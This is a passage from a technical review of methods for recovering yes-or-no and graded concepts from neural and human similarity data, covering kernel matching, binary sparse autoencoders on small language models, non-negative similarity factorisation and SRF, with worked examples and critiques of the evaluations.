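Kernel matching with separate weights assumes that concept directions are orthogonal. The four words show what can happen when they aren't. If "royal" and "female" meet at 60 degrees, the best possible non-negative fit without a penalty is:

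| Concept | True weight | Weight in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| royal | 4 | 3.33 |
| female | 1 | 0.33 |
| {queen} | 0 | 1.33 |
| {man} | 0 | 1.33 |

This solution accounts for more than 96% of the squared kernel, but two concepts that were not used to generate the data have four times the weight of "female". They appear because the overlap between the directions puts man and queen farther from the centre than king and woman. Orthogonal concepts can best approximate this difference with single-item concepts for man and queen.

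Allowing only two concepts doesn't solve the problem. "Royal" and "female" together account for 17 of the 19 units of squared kernel, but "royal" and {queen} account for 17.125, so a perfect search would return the wrong pair. More data of the same kind would not help.

The low-rank procedure works on this example because P depends only on the space that the concepts span, not on the angle. But the procedure requires that space to be known, and noise obscures it. The full-rank procedure can tolerate noise, but it fails when the concepts' directions overlap.

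Matching activations with free directions can in principle handle both the 60-degree example and noise. It fits the example exactly with the concepts "royal" and "female", and noise adds error without making a fit impossible. But it needs a limit on the number of concepts, because giving each item its own concept always fits the activations.

### Simulations and word embeddings

Alleman and Fusi tested the reliability of their algorithms on extensive simulated data. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the concepts and can compare them with the ones the algorithm returns, ignoring their order and whether each is negated.

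Such a comparison also needs a baseline. Suppose there are 100 items and every concept applies to half of them. A random concept or its negation, whichever matches better, will agree with a given true concept on about 54 items. If an algorithm returns 45 random concepts, the best match among them will typically agree on about 62 items. An average agreement of 62% would therefore be no better than guessing, although it might look like partial success.

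Simulations can show how noise or overlapping directions affect an algorithm, but only for the kinds of data the researcher simulates. As with additive clustering, success on artificial data is weak evidence of success on real data.

Alleman and Fusi also used their algorithms to interpret word embeddings, where they expected some compositional structure. This is reasonable, since vector arithmetic solves some analogies well. Korchinski and colleagues later derived this regularity from a model in which yes-or-no attributes define each word, and report that an analogy can still hold after all the word pairs that illustrate it are removed from the text. Word embeddings are therefore a favourable case, and success with them would be little evidence that the algorithms work on representations with no known compositional structure.

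The correct concepts for real embeddings are unknown, so it is harder to tell whether a recovered concept is right. A good fit isn't enough, because binary concepts can also approximate a continuous quantity. Suppose words vary along one direction by a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single concept, "above one half", accounts for 75% of the variance. Adding a concept that divides each half in two raises this to 94%, and a third that divides each quarter in two raises it to 98%. The three concepts are the first three binary digits of the quantity. The second groups words between 0.25 and 0.5 with words between 0.75 and 1, which is not a property anyone would expect a network to use.

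Comparing the fit with that of principal component analysis can show when binary concepts don't suit the data. For a given number of components, principal component analysis always accounts for at least as much variance as binary concepts do, because its coordinates can be any real numbers. In the example, one principal component accounts for all the variance and one binary concept for only 75%. For the four words, two principal components and two binary concepts both account for all of it. A large gap suggests that the binary restriction doesn't suit the data, although a poor search for the concepts can also cause one.

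Alleman and Fusi published the paper at UniReps, a workshop on comparing representations in different neural models. UniReps received 106 submissions in 2024, of which 25 were proceedings papers. Two lists of Alleman's publications, ML Anthology's *Alleman, Matteo* and *Matteo Alleman*, include no later version or sequel. Alleman and Fusi present their simple algorithms as a promising direction rather than a finished solution, which fits their answer of "sort of".

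## Binary autoencoders, 2025 to 2026: rebuilding activations instead of similarities

Alleman and Fusi's algorithms search for the concepts of a fixed set of items. The main alternative is to train an autoencoder, a network that computes an item's concepts from its activations and then approximately rebuilds the activations from those concepts. Once trained, it can process new items. The usual kind gives each concept a strength instead of marking it present or absent, but since 2025 several groups have trained binary versions on language model activations.

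### Sparse autoencoders

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form of a *sparse autoencoder*. For an activation vector x,

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each entry of the code f, and σ typically sets negative results to zero. Researchers call the entries of f features, and these usually far outnumber the neurons. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by the corresponding entry of f. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping the code sparse, which here means that most entries are zero for any one item, so each item has few concepts. Some versions enforce sparsity with a penalty, while others use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

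If the code contained only zeros and ones, the decoder would be the concept model X = W Sᵀ with an added constant. The columns of W_dec would be the concept directions, and each item's code would be its row of S. But the exact algorithms of Slawski, Jaffe, Kueng and their colleagues require linearly independent directions, which is impossible with more features than neurons. Their guarantees therefore don't apply, and the solution depends on the sparsity rule and the training.

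### Forcing the code to 0 or 1

In a continuous code, a feature's meaning can depend on how strongly it activates. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to unrelated text below that. An explanation based on its strongest activations would be wrong for the weak ones.

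The remedy is an extra step after TopK that sets every positive entry to 1 and everything else to 0. This loses differences of degree. A continuous code can give "royal" a strength of 1 for queens and 0.7 for duchesses, but a binary code needs another concept to represent that difference, or the reconstruction will contain an error.

The step also blocks training by gradient descent, which changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. A small change in the input to a step almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero. Quirke and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the real step but calculates the gradient as if the step were a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at the threshold and only 0.007 five units above it, so training mostly changes the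 features that are close to switching on or off.

They tested the method on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M (layers 0, 9, 18 and 27) and SmolLM2-1.7B (layers 0, 7, 14 and 21). An item here is a token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Most of the experiments used a *transcoder*, which has the same design as an autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so its concepts describe what the layer computes.

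To measure what a code loses, the researchers replaced the language model's activations with ones reconstructed from the code and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They plotted this increase in loss for various values of k, and it was larger for binary codes than for continuous TopK codes. A variant that divides the features into k groups and switches on the largest one in each group improved reconstruction.

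Binary codes were also harder to train. When Quirke and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, almost all of the binary autoencoders' features fell out of use, a failure they call near-complete index collapse. They had to switch to a different algorithm.

### Interpretability and how often features fire

To score the features, Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 from each of the four layers. The language model Llama 3.1 read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. Using that explanation, the model then tried to pick out the activating passages from a new set of 50 that activated the feature and 50 that did not. In a second test, called fuzzing, it judged whether a highlighted token activated the feature. Both tests report an F₁ score, which is 1 if the model finds every activation without false alarms.

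On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and value of k the researchers compared. But when they weighted each feature by how often it fires, the continuous transcoders scored slightly higher.

The reason is a small number of binary features that fire very often. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Such features barely affect an unweighted average. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 50% and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.896, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57, because most activations belong to the one poor feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had criticised unweighted averages on these grounds in March 2025.

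Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once hidden in weak activations moved into these frequent features. If so, a binary code keeps the uninterpretable part of the activations but makes it easier to see.

The larger model gave a more favourable result, with k = 32 and scores averaged over four layers:

| Test on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
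| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary transcoder stayed ahead after weighting. But this was a single training run, whereas the experiments on the smaller model used three runs for each setting, so it isn't enough evidence that the problem disappears in larger models.

The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could recognise known concepts from a few features. In their table, binary codes for the smaller model scored lower than continuous ones in layer 0 (64.5 against 69.4) but higher in layers 9, 18 and 27, both before and after some extra training. In layer 9, for example, they scored 66.9 against 60.3 before the extra training. This differs from the researchers' written summary, which says that binary codes did worse until both kinds had the extra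 training.

### Sparsity across inputs

TopK limits how many features each input can switch on, but not how many inputs can switch on each feature. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs can switch on 10 of 400 features. If the activations are spread evenly, each feature is on for 25 inputs, but TopK also allows one feature to be on for all 1,000 and many others for none. Researchers call the always-on feature dense and the never-on features dead.

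Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, suspect that dense features are several concepts merged into one. Their Binary Autoencoder has no limit on the number of active features per input. It switches a feature on whenever the encoder's weighted sum is at least zero, and trains through this step with a sigmoid, as Quirke and colleagues do. Its penalty applies to a batch of 512 inputs at once:

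loss = reconstruction error + α_e × entropy + α_c × covariance

The entropy term adds up −p log₂ p over all features, where p is the share of the batch for which a feature is on. The covariance term adds up the absolute covariances between different features, which discourages features from switching on and off together. It also makes the sum of the separate entropies a better estimate of the information in the whole code, since two copies of a feature would otherwise count twice.

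The formula Cho and colleagues published leaves out the second term of the usual entropy of a binary variable, −(1 − p) log₂(1 − p), but one of their tests suggests that they used it. They generated items by summing random subsets of r orthogonal directions, so that describing an item takes r bits, and the trained autoencoder's entropy was about r. If the autoencoder uses one feature for each direction, every feature is on half the time and the published formula gives only r/2. The test checks the total amount of information, not whether the features match the directions that generated the data.

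When the penalty includes both parts, a feature that is on for half the inputs adds 1 bit, and one that is on for 1% or 99% adds 0.08. The penalty is therefore lower for predictable features, whether they are rare or almost always on. The evaluation makes up for this by measuring how far a feature is from its average value, so if a feature is on 99% of the time, switching off counts as the significant event. This treats a concept and its negation as the same split, much as a centred kernel does.

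Cho and colleagues compared their method with five others on Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B. A feature counted as active if it was among the strongest features for more than eight inputs. For the interpretability score, a language model described what some of these inputs had in common and then judged whether the description also fitted others. These are the results for the Binary Autoencoder (BAE) and a TopK autoencoder:

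| Model and layer | Features | Active, TopK | Active, BAE | Score, TopK | Score, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 8,192 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 8,192 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 8,192 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 8,192 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 12,288 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

The Binary Autoencoder had the most active features, and so the fewest dead ones, of all six methods in every layer but the first. It also had no dense features (those active for a large share of inputs) in layer 11, while the ordinary autoencoders had some. But TopK's features were easier to interpret in every layer. Cho and colleagues reply that their method also finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and that its average score becomes the highest if some of the low-scoring features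 are left out. The second argument is weak because leaving out low scores would raise any method's average.

They also report that making the code binary loses no significant information. That is fair for the comparison with TopK, whose reconstruction errors were only somewhat smaller. In layer 14, however, an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty on strengths had an error of 0.00003, compared with 0.04 for the binary one.

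Making the code binary does not by itself prevent dense features. Quirke and colleagues found more of them after the change, while Cho and colleagues found fewer. The results probably differ because only Cho and colleagues used a penalty across inputs, although the two groups also measured activity differently.

Some of the extra features may be pieces of continuous quantities. Cho and colleagues read several bits together as one binary number before decoding. With four bits per number, the reconstruction error in layer 11 fell from 0.011 to 0.0066, and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. They take this to mean that single bits had split up quantities that four bits could represent as one feature.

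A training penalty can also determine how common the concepts are. The autoencoder in *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) gives each document a 16-bit code. Iacus and Qi applied it to 127,600 news items, using embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns each text into a single vector. One penalty pushes each document towards six active bits, and another pushes each bit towards being active in 37.5% (6/16) of documents. After training, documents had 5.94 active bits on average, and each bit was active in 33.7% to 39.6% of them. These frequencies result from the penalties, so they are not evidence that the embeddings contain 16 equally common concepts. Iacus and Qi also warn that the complete codes depend partly on the random starting point of training.

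### What reconstruction leaves open

Any concepts that match the kernel exactly can also rebuild the activations. The reverse is not true, because kernel matching with separate weights assumes that the concepts' directions are orthogonal, while an autoencoder allows any angle between them.

This freedom means that similar items can have very different codes. Suppose eight items lie on a line at positions 0 to 7, and an autoencoder has three concepts with directions of 4, 2 and 1 along that line. Each item's code is then its position in binary, and the reconstruction is perfect. The neighbours 3 and 4 have the codes 011 and 100, which differ in every bit, while 0 and 4 have the codes 000 and 100, which differ in only one. Comparing the items by their shared concepts would therefore give the wrong neighbours. Cho and colleagues combined bits into numbers, which produces codes of this kind.

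Kernel matching rules out such codes, but an exact match with orthogonal directions can't contain more linearly independent concepts than neurons, because the kernel's rank can't exceed the number of neurons. The Binary Autoencoder's directions can overlap, which lets it have four times as many features as neurons. If networks use more concepts than they have neurons, kernel matching with orthogonal directions can only approximate them.

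Kernel matching also has no encoder. It returns concepts only for the items in the table, so a researcher has to work out a rule for finding the concepts of a new item. In the example with man at (0, 0) and king at (2, 0), suppose a new word, "duchess", is at (1.6, 0.9). Its similarity is 3.2 to king and 0 to man. King and man differ only in "royal", which has a weight of 4, so the estimate for "royal" is (3.2 − 0)/4 = 0.8, which rounds to 1. Most sets of items contain no pair that differs in only one concept, so the rule has to combine many similarities, and noise in any of them can affect the result.

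### Measuring similarity preservation

Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, propose measuring directly whether codes preserve similarity, by which they mean which inputs belong together. They compared several methods on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Every code had 1,024 bits, of which 16 were on. They used four measures:

- The first is the average number of bits that two images of the same digit share, minus the average for images of different digits, divided by 16. If these averages were 6 and 2, the result would be 0.25.
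- The second replaces the average over all other digits with the most similar one. A code that confuses fours with nines then can't make up for it by separating the other digits well.
- The third takes the 30 images with the most similar codes to a given image and counts how many show the same digit.
- The fourth ignores the labels. It ranks pairs of images by how similar their pixels are and by how many bits they share, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

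The fourth is closest to kernel matching, but it counts every shared bit equally and compares only the order of the similarities, not their size.

No method was best on all four. An autoencoder that switches on one bit in each of 16 groups typically did best on the first two. A version of Competitive Sparse Codes did best on the third and was the only method that consistently grouped digits better than the raw pixels did. In this method, groups of units learn typical patterns from small regions of the image without any reconstruction loss. Dictionary learning, which finds a continuous sparse code that was made binary only afterwards, came last among the trained methods on all four. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the late conversion, which discards much of what the method learned.

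Training for reconstruction can therefore preserve a good deal of similarity, though nothing guarantees it. When the researchers gave reconstruction more weight in the autoencoder, its scores on the first two measures went up, but some bits were on much more often than others. Ramos and colleagues count even use of the bits as part of sparsity, because the number of active bits per image was fixed. Competitive Sparse Codes was the only method to come close to perfectly even use while preserving some similarity.

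The researchers measured the codes on the same small images they used for training, so these results are not evidence of how well the binary autoencoders for language models preserve similarity.

### Data, computation and access

Kernel matching needs only the similarities between activations, but an autoencoder needs the activations themselves, so a researcher has to be able to run the model and record them. Measuring the loss with the codes put back into the model also requires the ability to change its activations.

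But an autoencoder can use far more data than similarity matching can, because it processes items in batches and never compares every pair. Quirke and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens in most experiments. Comparing every pair of those tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. Even the 127,600 news items of Iacus and Qi would give about 8 billion pairs. Quirke and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 500 hours on an A100, a processor widely used to train AI models, plus about 100 hours of preliminary work.

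Researchers have trained continuous autoencoders on large language models, including a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4. Work on binary autoencoders has used much smaller models. The largest that Quirke and colleagues used has 1.7 billion parameters, and Cho and colleagues, who cite limited computing power, stopped at 3 billion. Alleman and Fusi had tested their factorisation only on simulated data and word embeddings, so even these small language models are a harder test.

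## Non-negative and sparse similarity matching, to 2026

Symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation also matches the similarities between items, but it allows for differences of degree, so a duchess can be less royal than a queen. It looks for a matrix H, with no negative entries, such that

K ≈ HHᵀ

Each row of H belongs to an item and each column to a *dimension*, the graded counterpart of a concept. Each entry, called a *loading*, measures how strongly the item has that dimension. Orthogonal yes-or-no concepts are the special case in which every column contains only zeros and one other value, the square root of the concept's weight. With the same number of columns, the best graded fit is therefore at least as good as the best binary one.

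HHᵀ can't contain negative similarities, but every centred kernel does, because each of its rows adds up to zero, so the method has to work without centring. As in additive clustering, two items don't become more similar by lacking the same property, so a split in which both sides matter takes two dimensions. *Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Trifactorization* (2021) points out that some kernels have no exact solution even though they have no negative entries or eigenvalues.

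### Why the columns tend to be sparse

Suppose "duchess", again at (1.6, 0.9), joins man, king, woman and queen. Man's similarities are all zero. The others are:

| | king | woman | queen | duchess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| queen | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| duchess | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.37 |

The similarity of king and woman is the sum of the products of their loadings over all dimensions. The sum is 0 and no product can be negative, so every product is 0 and no dimension includes both words. If negative loadings were allowed, the products could cancel. For the original four words, the eigenvectors of the kernel give loadings of 1.91 and −0.58 for king, and 0.29 and 0.96 for woman. The products are 0.55 and −0.55, which sum to 0.

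The rest of the kernel determines the rows of H for queen and duchess. The rows for king and woman are at right angles, with squared lengths of 4 and 1, so their sum has a squared length of 5. Queen's row has the same squared length as that sum and the same similarity to king and to woman, so it must be the sum. By the same reasoning, duchess's row is 0.8 times king's plus 0.9 times woman's. With two dimensions, the only solution (apart from the order of the columns) has one column for "royal" and one for "female", with loadings of 1.6 and 0.9 for duchess.

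Small but nonzero similarities have a weaker effect. Two items' similarity is at least the product of their loadings on any one dimension. If the similarity is 0.01, then on every dimension at least one of the two items has a loading of 0.1 or less.

### When the graded solution is not unique

Rotating all the rows of H together leaves HHᵀ unchanged, so a solution can be unique only if every rotation makes some loading negative, except those that only reorder the columns. In the example, this holds because king and woman each lie on an axis. The general condition is *separability*, which requires each dimension to have at least one item that has only that dimension. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes several uniqueness results for ordinary, non-symmetric factorisation that depend on this condition. In the symmetric case, separability is sufficient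 by itself, because a rotation that keeps the items on the axes non-negative can only reorder the axes.

A unique solution also requires each column to have a positive entry somewhere that any other given column has a zero. Nested concepts break this rule. Suppose dogs have the concept "animal", sparrows have both "animal" and "bird", and both concepts have a weight of 1. Nothing is a bird without being an animal, so the columns can rotate. A rotation of 30 degrees gives:

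| | animal | bird | Rotated column 1 | Rotated column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

Both versions give a similarity of 1 between dog and sparrow, 1 between dog and itself and 2 between sparrow and itself, as does any rotation from 0 to 45 degrees. Binary concepts allow only one solution here, because the similarity of dog and sparrow fixes the weight of their shared concept at 1, which leaves a weight of 0 for {dog} and 1 for {sparrow}. Allowing partial membership in a concept therefore makes the solution non-unique in a common case, since many familiar categories are nested.

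No simple test for uniqueness covers every kernel. Shaked-Monderer (2020), in *On the number of CP factorizations of a completely positive matrix*, notes that a matrix can have infinitely many exact factorisations and proves a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness when no three items are all similar to one another. Under that restriction, no dimension can include three or more items, so the result is of little use for concepts that many items share.

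The number of zeros in H gives a rough check on whether the solution is unique. There are r(r − 1)/2 independent ways to rotate r dimensions, and each zero blocks rotation in only one direction, so blocking all rotations takes at least r(r − 1)/2 + 1 zeros. *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory* (2019) studies solutions with exactly this many. For 40 dimensions the minimum is 781, about 1% of the loadings if there are 1,854 items. But the zeros must also be in the right places. Adding more dogs to the example adds zeros to the "bird" column without removing the ambiguity. Even when the zeros block every small rotation, a very different solution may exist.

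### Networks that learn to match similarities

Neuroscientists studied similarity matching for a different reason: to explain how a brain might learn from one input at a time. Pehlevan and colleagues designed networks whose outputs have roughly the same inner products as their inputs. Each connection changes only in response to the activity of the neurons it joins, which is called a local or Hebbian learning rule. But if the inner products match exactly, the outputs are just a rotated copy of the inputs.

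Luther and Seung (2022), in *Kernel Similarity Matching with Hebbian Neural Networks*, therefore matched a nonlinear similarity f, such as one that falls off with distance. For inputs x and outputs y, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n²) Σ [f(xᵢ, xⱼ) − yᵢ·yⱼ]²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The leading eigenvectors of the kernel solve this problem, but computing them requires every pair. Luther and Seung instead minimised an upper bound that compares each input only with one stored template per neuron. A neuron responds to inputs that resemble its template, and the other neurons inhibit it. Learning moves the template towards the inputs that activate the neuron, and it strengthens the inhibition between neurons whose responses are correlated.

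They trained a network of 16 neurons on 1,600 points along two interleaved half circles. The templates spread out along the curves, and each neuron responded mainly to points near its template, although nothing required the outputs to be non-negative. These data are continuous except for which half circle a point is on. Sparse, selective responses are therefore not evidence that the data contain yes-or-no concepts.

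The network matched the kernel well with up to 16 neurons, but adding more made the match worse. Using the learned templates in the Nyström method, a standard way to approximate a kernel, worked better than using the network's own responses.

### From sparse coding to kernel matching

Sparse coding, like a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds activations from a few directions per item, but it finds each item's code by optimisation instead of with an encoder. Choudhary, Masset and Ba (2025), in *Implicit Generative Modeling by Kernel Similarity Matching*, prove that one version of it is equivalent to a form of kernel matching. The starting point is to minimise

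(1/2n)‖X − WZ‖² + (λ/n) Σ|z| + (ω/2)‖W‖²

W contains the directions, as before. Z replaces Sᵀ and contains the graded codes, one column per item. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the codes sparse. The third stops the method from shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions to compensate, which would lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

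The derivation has three steps:

1. The minimum over W and Z is the same whichever of them one solves for first, so one can hold Z fixed and solve for W.
2. With Z fixed, this is a least-squares problem. Its only solution is W = (1/n) X Zᵀ G⁻¹, where G = (1/n) ZZᵀ + ωI.
3. Putting this W back into the objective removes it from the problem. The remaining terms, apart from a constant, are

−(1/2n²) trace(K Zᵀ G⁻¹ Z) + (λ/n) Σ|z|

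The trace is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's similarity in K times the similarity of their codes, zᵢᵀG⁻¹zⱼ. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours similar codes for similar activations, although the sparsity penalty limits how closely they can match.

This matching is looser than K ≈ HHᵀ because G⁻¹ compensates for correlations between the codes. As ω approaches zero, (1/n) ZᵀG⁻¹Z becomes the projection onto the span of the codes. The trace term then measures the same thing as trace(P_S K) in the earlier formula for the error that remains after fitting W to binary concepts. The method therefore works even when directions overlap, and its solution also provides W, which plain kernel matching does not.

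Choudhary and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 artificial items in 30 dimensions, built from 16 known directions with 12.5% of the code entries active. It recovered the directions and codes, but the search started from the true directions plus some noise. The test shows that the method stays near a good solution but does not show that it can find one from scratch. On about 9,000 images of handwritten digits, 500 learned directions accounted for 78% of the variance. On patches of natural scenes, 192 directions accounted for 86%.

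A second version requires each item's loadings to be non-negative and add up to 1, and it favours directions close to the items that use them. With 12 directions on the half-circle data, most points used two neighbouring directions, so the method approximated each curve by short straight segments. Additive clustering similarly covered the magnitude of the digits with overlapping runs of numbers.

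### Similarity-Based Representation Factorization

Mahner and colleagues developed the factorisation K ≈ HHᵀ into a general method for incomplete similarity tables, Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF). It minimises

½ Σ (Kᵢⱼ − hᵢ·hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is item i's row of H and the sum includes only the pairs whose similarity is known. There is no sparsity penalty, so any sparsity comes from non-negativity. The method assumes that it is a matter of chance which pairs are missing and that each item's similarity to itself is known.

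The optimiser, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps a complete working table alongside H. Suppose a pair's observed similarity is 0.8 and H currently predicts 0.4. The working value becomes a weighted average, (0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.5, where 3 is the setting Mahner and colleagues used throughout. The optimiser then adds the gap between the working value and the prediction as a correction, making the next target for H 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the pair's observed similarity is missing, the working value is the prediction, 0.4, so the pair does not pull H in either direction.

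To fit H to these targets, the program changes one loading at a time. With the others fixed, the squared error is a fourth-degree polynomial in that loading, which the program minimizes by solving a cubic equation. If the polynomial isn't convex, the program first adds the smallest quadratic term that makes it convex.

Mahner and colleagues prove that the optimiser's overall objective never rises if the setting is at least √2 and the predictions stay within the range of the data. The optimiser could still get stuck at a mediocre solution, so they ran the program from 30 random starts and kept the run most similar to the others. They didn't average the runs because an average of several solutions need not be a solution itself.

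### Choosing the number of dimensions

The usual way to choose the number of dimensions is to hide some similarities, fit the rest and see which number best predicts the hidden ones. Similarity tables cause a problem here because their entries depend on one another. In the example with two dimensions, the similarity of queen and duchess follows from their similarities to king and woman:

(4 × 3.2)/4 + (1 × 0.9)/1 = 4.1

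Hiding this entry therefore tests nothing, since the remaining entries already determine it. In noise-free data, a model with too many dimensions also predicts it perfectly, so the error stops falling at the right number of dimensions but does not rise as more are added. With r dimensions and n items, nr − r(r + 1)/2 well-chosen similarities determine all the others, provided each item's similarity to itself is known. For 40 dimensions and 1,854 items, that is 73,340 pairs, or 4.3% of the total. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation would train on 80% of the pairs.

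Mahner and colleagues respond by discarding some pairs before cross-validation. They count the leading eigenvectors of the kernel that stay stable when random pairs are removed, then find the smallest share of pairs, p\*, that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those eigenvectors. They arrange the folds so that each training set contains about that share.

They state that this keeps the training sets below the size at which the hidden entries become predictable. But the rule does not check that directly, and p\* was often high. It was 0.71 for one set of 1,854 images, so each fold trained on 71% of the pairs instead of 80%. This may still be a fair test, because random pairs are less informative than well-chosen ones and real data are noisy, but the chosen number of dimensions is best read as an estimate.

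The simulations give more direct support. Across different true numbers of dimensions, amounts of missing data and noise levels, the method estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than the scree test and parallel analysis, two standard eigenvalue-based techniques.

Mahner and colleagues also argue that a slightly wrong number does little harm, but they support this with a lower bound on the relative error in H, and the actual error may be larger. The bound is (1 − (r/r\*)^¼)², where r\* is the right number and r is the one used. It is 3.6% when r is twice r\*.

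### Simulations and statistical power

In the recovery simulations, each item's loadings were non-negative and added up to 1. One parameter controlled whether an item loaded mostly on one dimension or a little on many. SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when they overlapped little or moderately, and recovery declined as the loadings became more diffuse. This decline would be expected from the theory, because diffuse loadings contain few of the near-zero values that block rotations. Noise lowered recovery only modestly. Leaving gaps in the table worked better than filling them with the median or with values from similar items.

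These tests were favourable to SRF because the data came from the same model that SRF fits, and the researchers gave the program the true number of dimensions when they measured recovery.

Further simulations compared SRF with representational similarity analysis, which tests a hypothesis such as "animacy matters" by correlating a matrix for that property with the whole similarity matrix. A weak property can be hidden because the similarity matrix also reflects every other property. In the kernel for man, king, woman and queen, the matrix for "royal" correlates at 0.97 with the similarities between different words, but the matrix for "female" correlates at only 0.05. The test would almost certainly fail to detect "female", even though it is a true concept and the data contain no noise. Factorising the kernel first gives "female" its own column, which matches the hypothesis exactly.

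Mahner and colleagues tested this on two kinds of artificial data. In the first, four unrelated properties, each with at least three categories, determined the similarities. This is a model of yes-or-no concepts, one for each category. In the second, each data set contained 50 objects and five graded, correlated dimensions from an earlier study of human judgements. The researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how many true properties each method detected.

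SRF detected them at higher noise levels than the whole-matrix comparison did, and its advantage was larger for the correlated dimensions. The whole-matrix comparison did worst on dimensions that contributed little variance, such as "fluffy/soft". To avoid favouring SRF, the researchers matched its dimensions to the hypotheses using all the objects except the one under test. But they gave SRF the true number of dimensions, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate.

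### Brains, a vision model and human judgements

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. Its activations can be negative, so their inner products can be too. For such data, Mahner and colleagues use the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. This similarity is never negative and, like a centred kernel, depends only on distances.

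It also changes the concepts. Concepts that add up in the squared distance multiply in this kernel. With man, king, woman and queen, σ is 0.8, and one exact set of concepts for the result is:

| Concept | Weight |
|---|---|
| royal; not royal | 0.44 each |
| female; male | 0.02 each |
| each word alone | 0.52 each |
| all four words | 0.02 |

The weight of "royal" was four times that of "female" in the activations and is now 18 times that of "female". The heaviest concepts each belong to a single word, which stands for a particular combination of the two original concepts. SRF uses far fewer dimensions than items, so it can't give every item its own dimension. But the length of a column from such a kernel is not a concept weight in the sense used for activations.

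These are the results for all the data sets. R² is the share of variance in the similarities that the dimensions explain, and reliability measures how well the dimensions from different random starts agree:

| Data | Items | Dimensions | R² | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | >0.99 |
| Human ratings of animals | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | >0.99 |
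| Human ratings of varied images | 120 | 6 | 0.86 | >0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CLIP activations | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Brain scans of one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Human word associations | 8,647 | 268 | – | 0.94 |

The median R² for the seven dense tables is 0.88. In the smallest data set, the method recovered the distinction between animate and inanimate things. CLIP's dimensions included colour as well as animacy.

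High reliability means the program returns much the same dimensions on each run, even though its objective has many local minima. But all the runs used the same data, and a method can be consistently wrong, as the earlier examples of misleading penalties showed.

R² is also an imperfect guide. It was lowest for the odd-one-out choices, where the similarity table is noisy because each pair appeared only about eight times across 4.7 million responses. Yet the 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of new choices, compared with 64.12% for an earlier 66-dimension model trained directly on the choices. Chance is 33.33%, and people agreed with one another on 67.67% of repeated questions. The predicted similarities also correlated at 0.90 with separate human ratings of 48 objects.

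In the word-association data, only 1.27% of word pairs had a positive association. Given one such pair and one pair without an association, the model assigned the higher similarity to the associated pair 95% of the time. This measures fit more than prediction, because the test used all 476,383 associated pairs, including those the model was fitted to, and the model had 2.3 million loadings. As stronger evidence, Mahner and colleagues used the loadings to predict nine kinds of word ratings that were not used to fit the model, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how pleasant a word is.

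### Turning graded loadings into yes-or-no concepts

A researcher who wants yes-or-no concepts could threshold the loadings, for example by counting an item as a member of a concept if its loading is at least half the largest in that column. This works well for king, woman, queen and duchess. It puts duchess in both "royal" and "female", and loses only the difference between duchess and queen.

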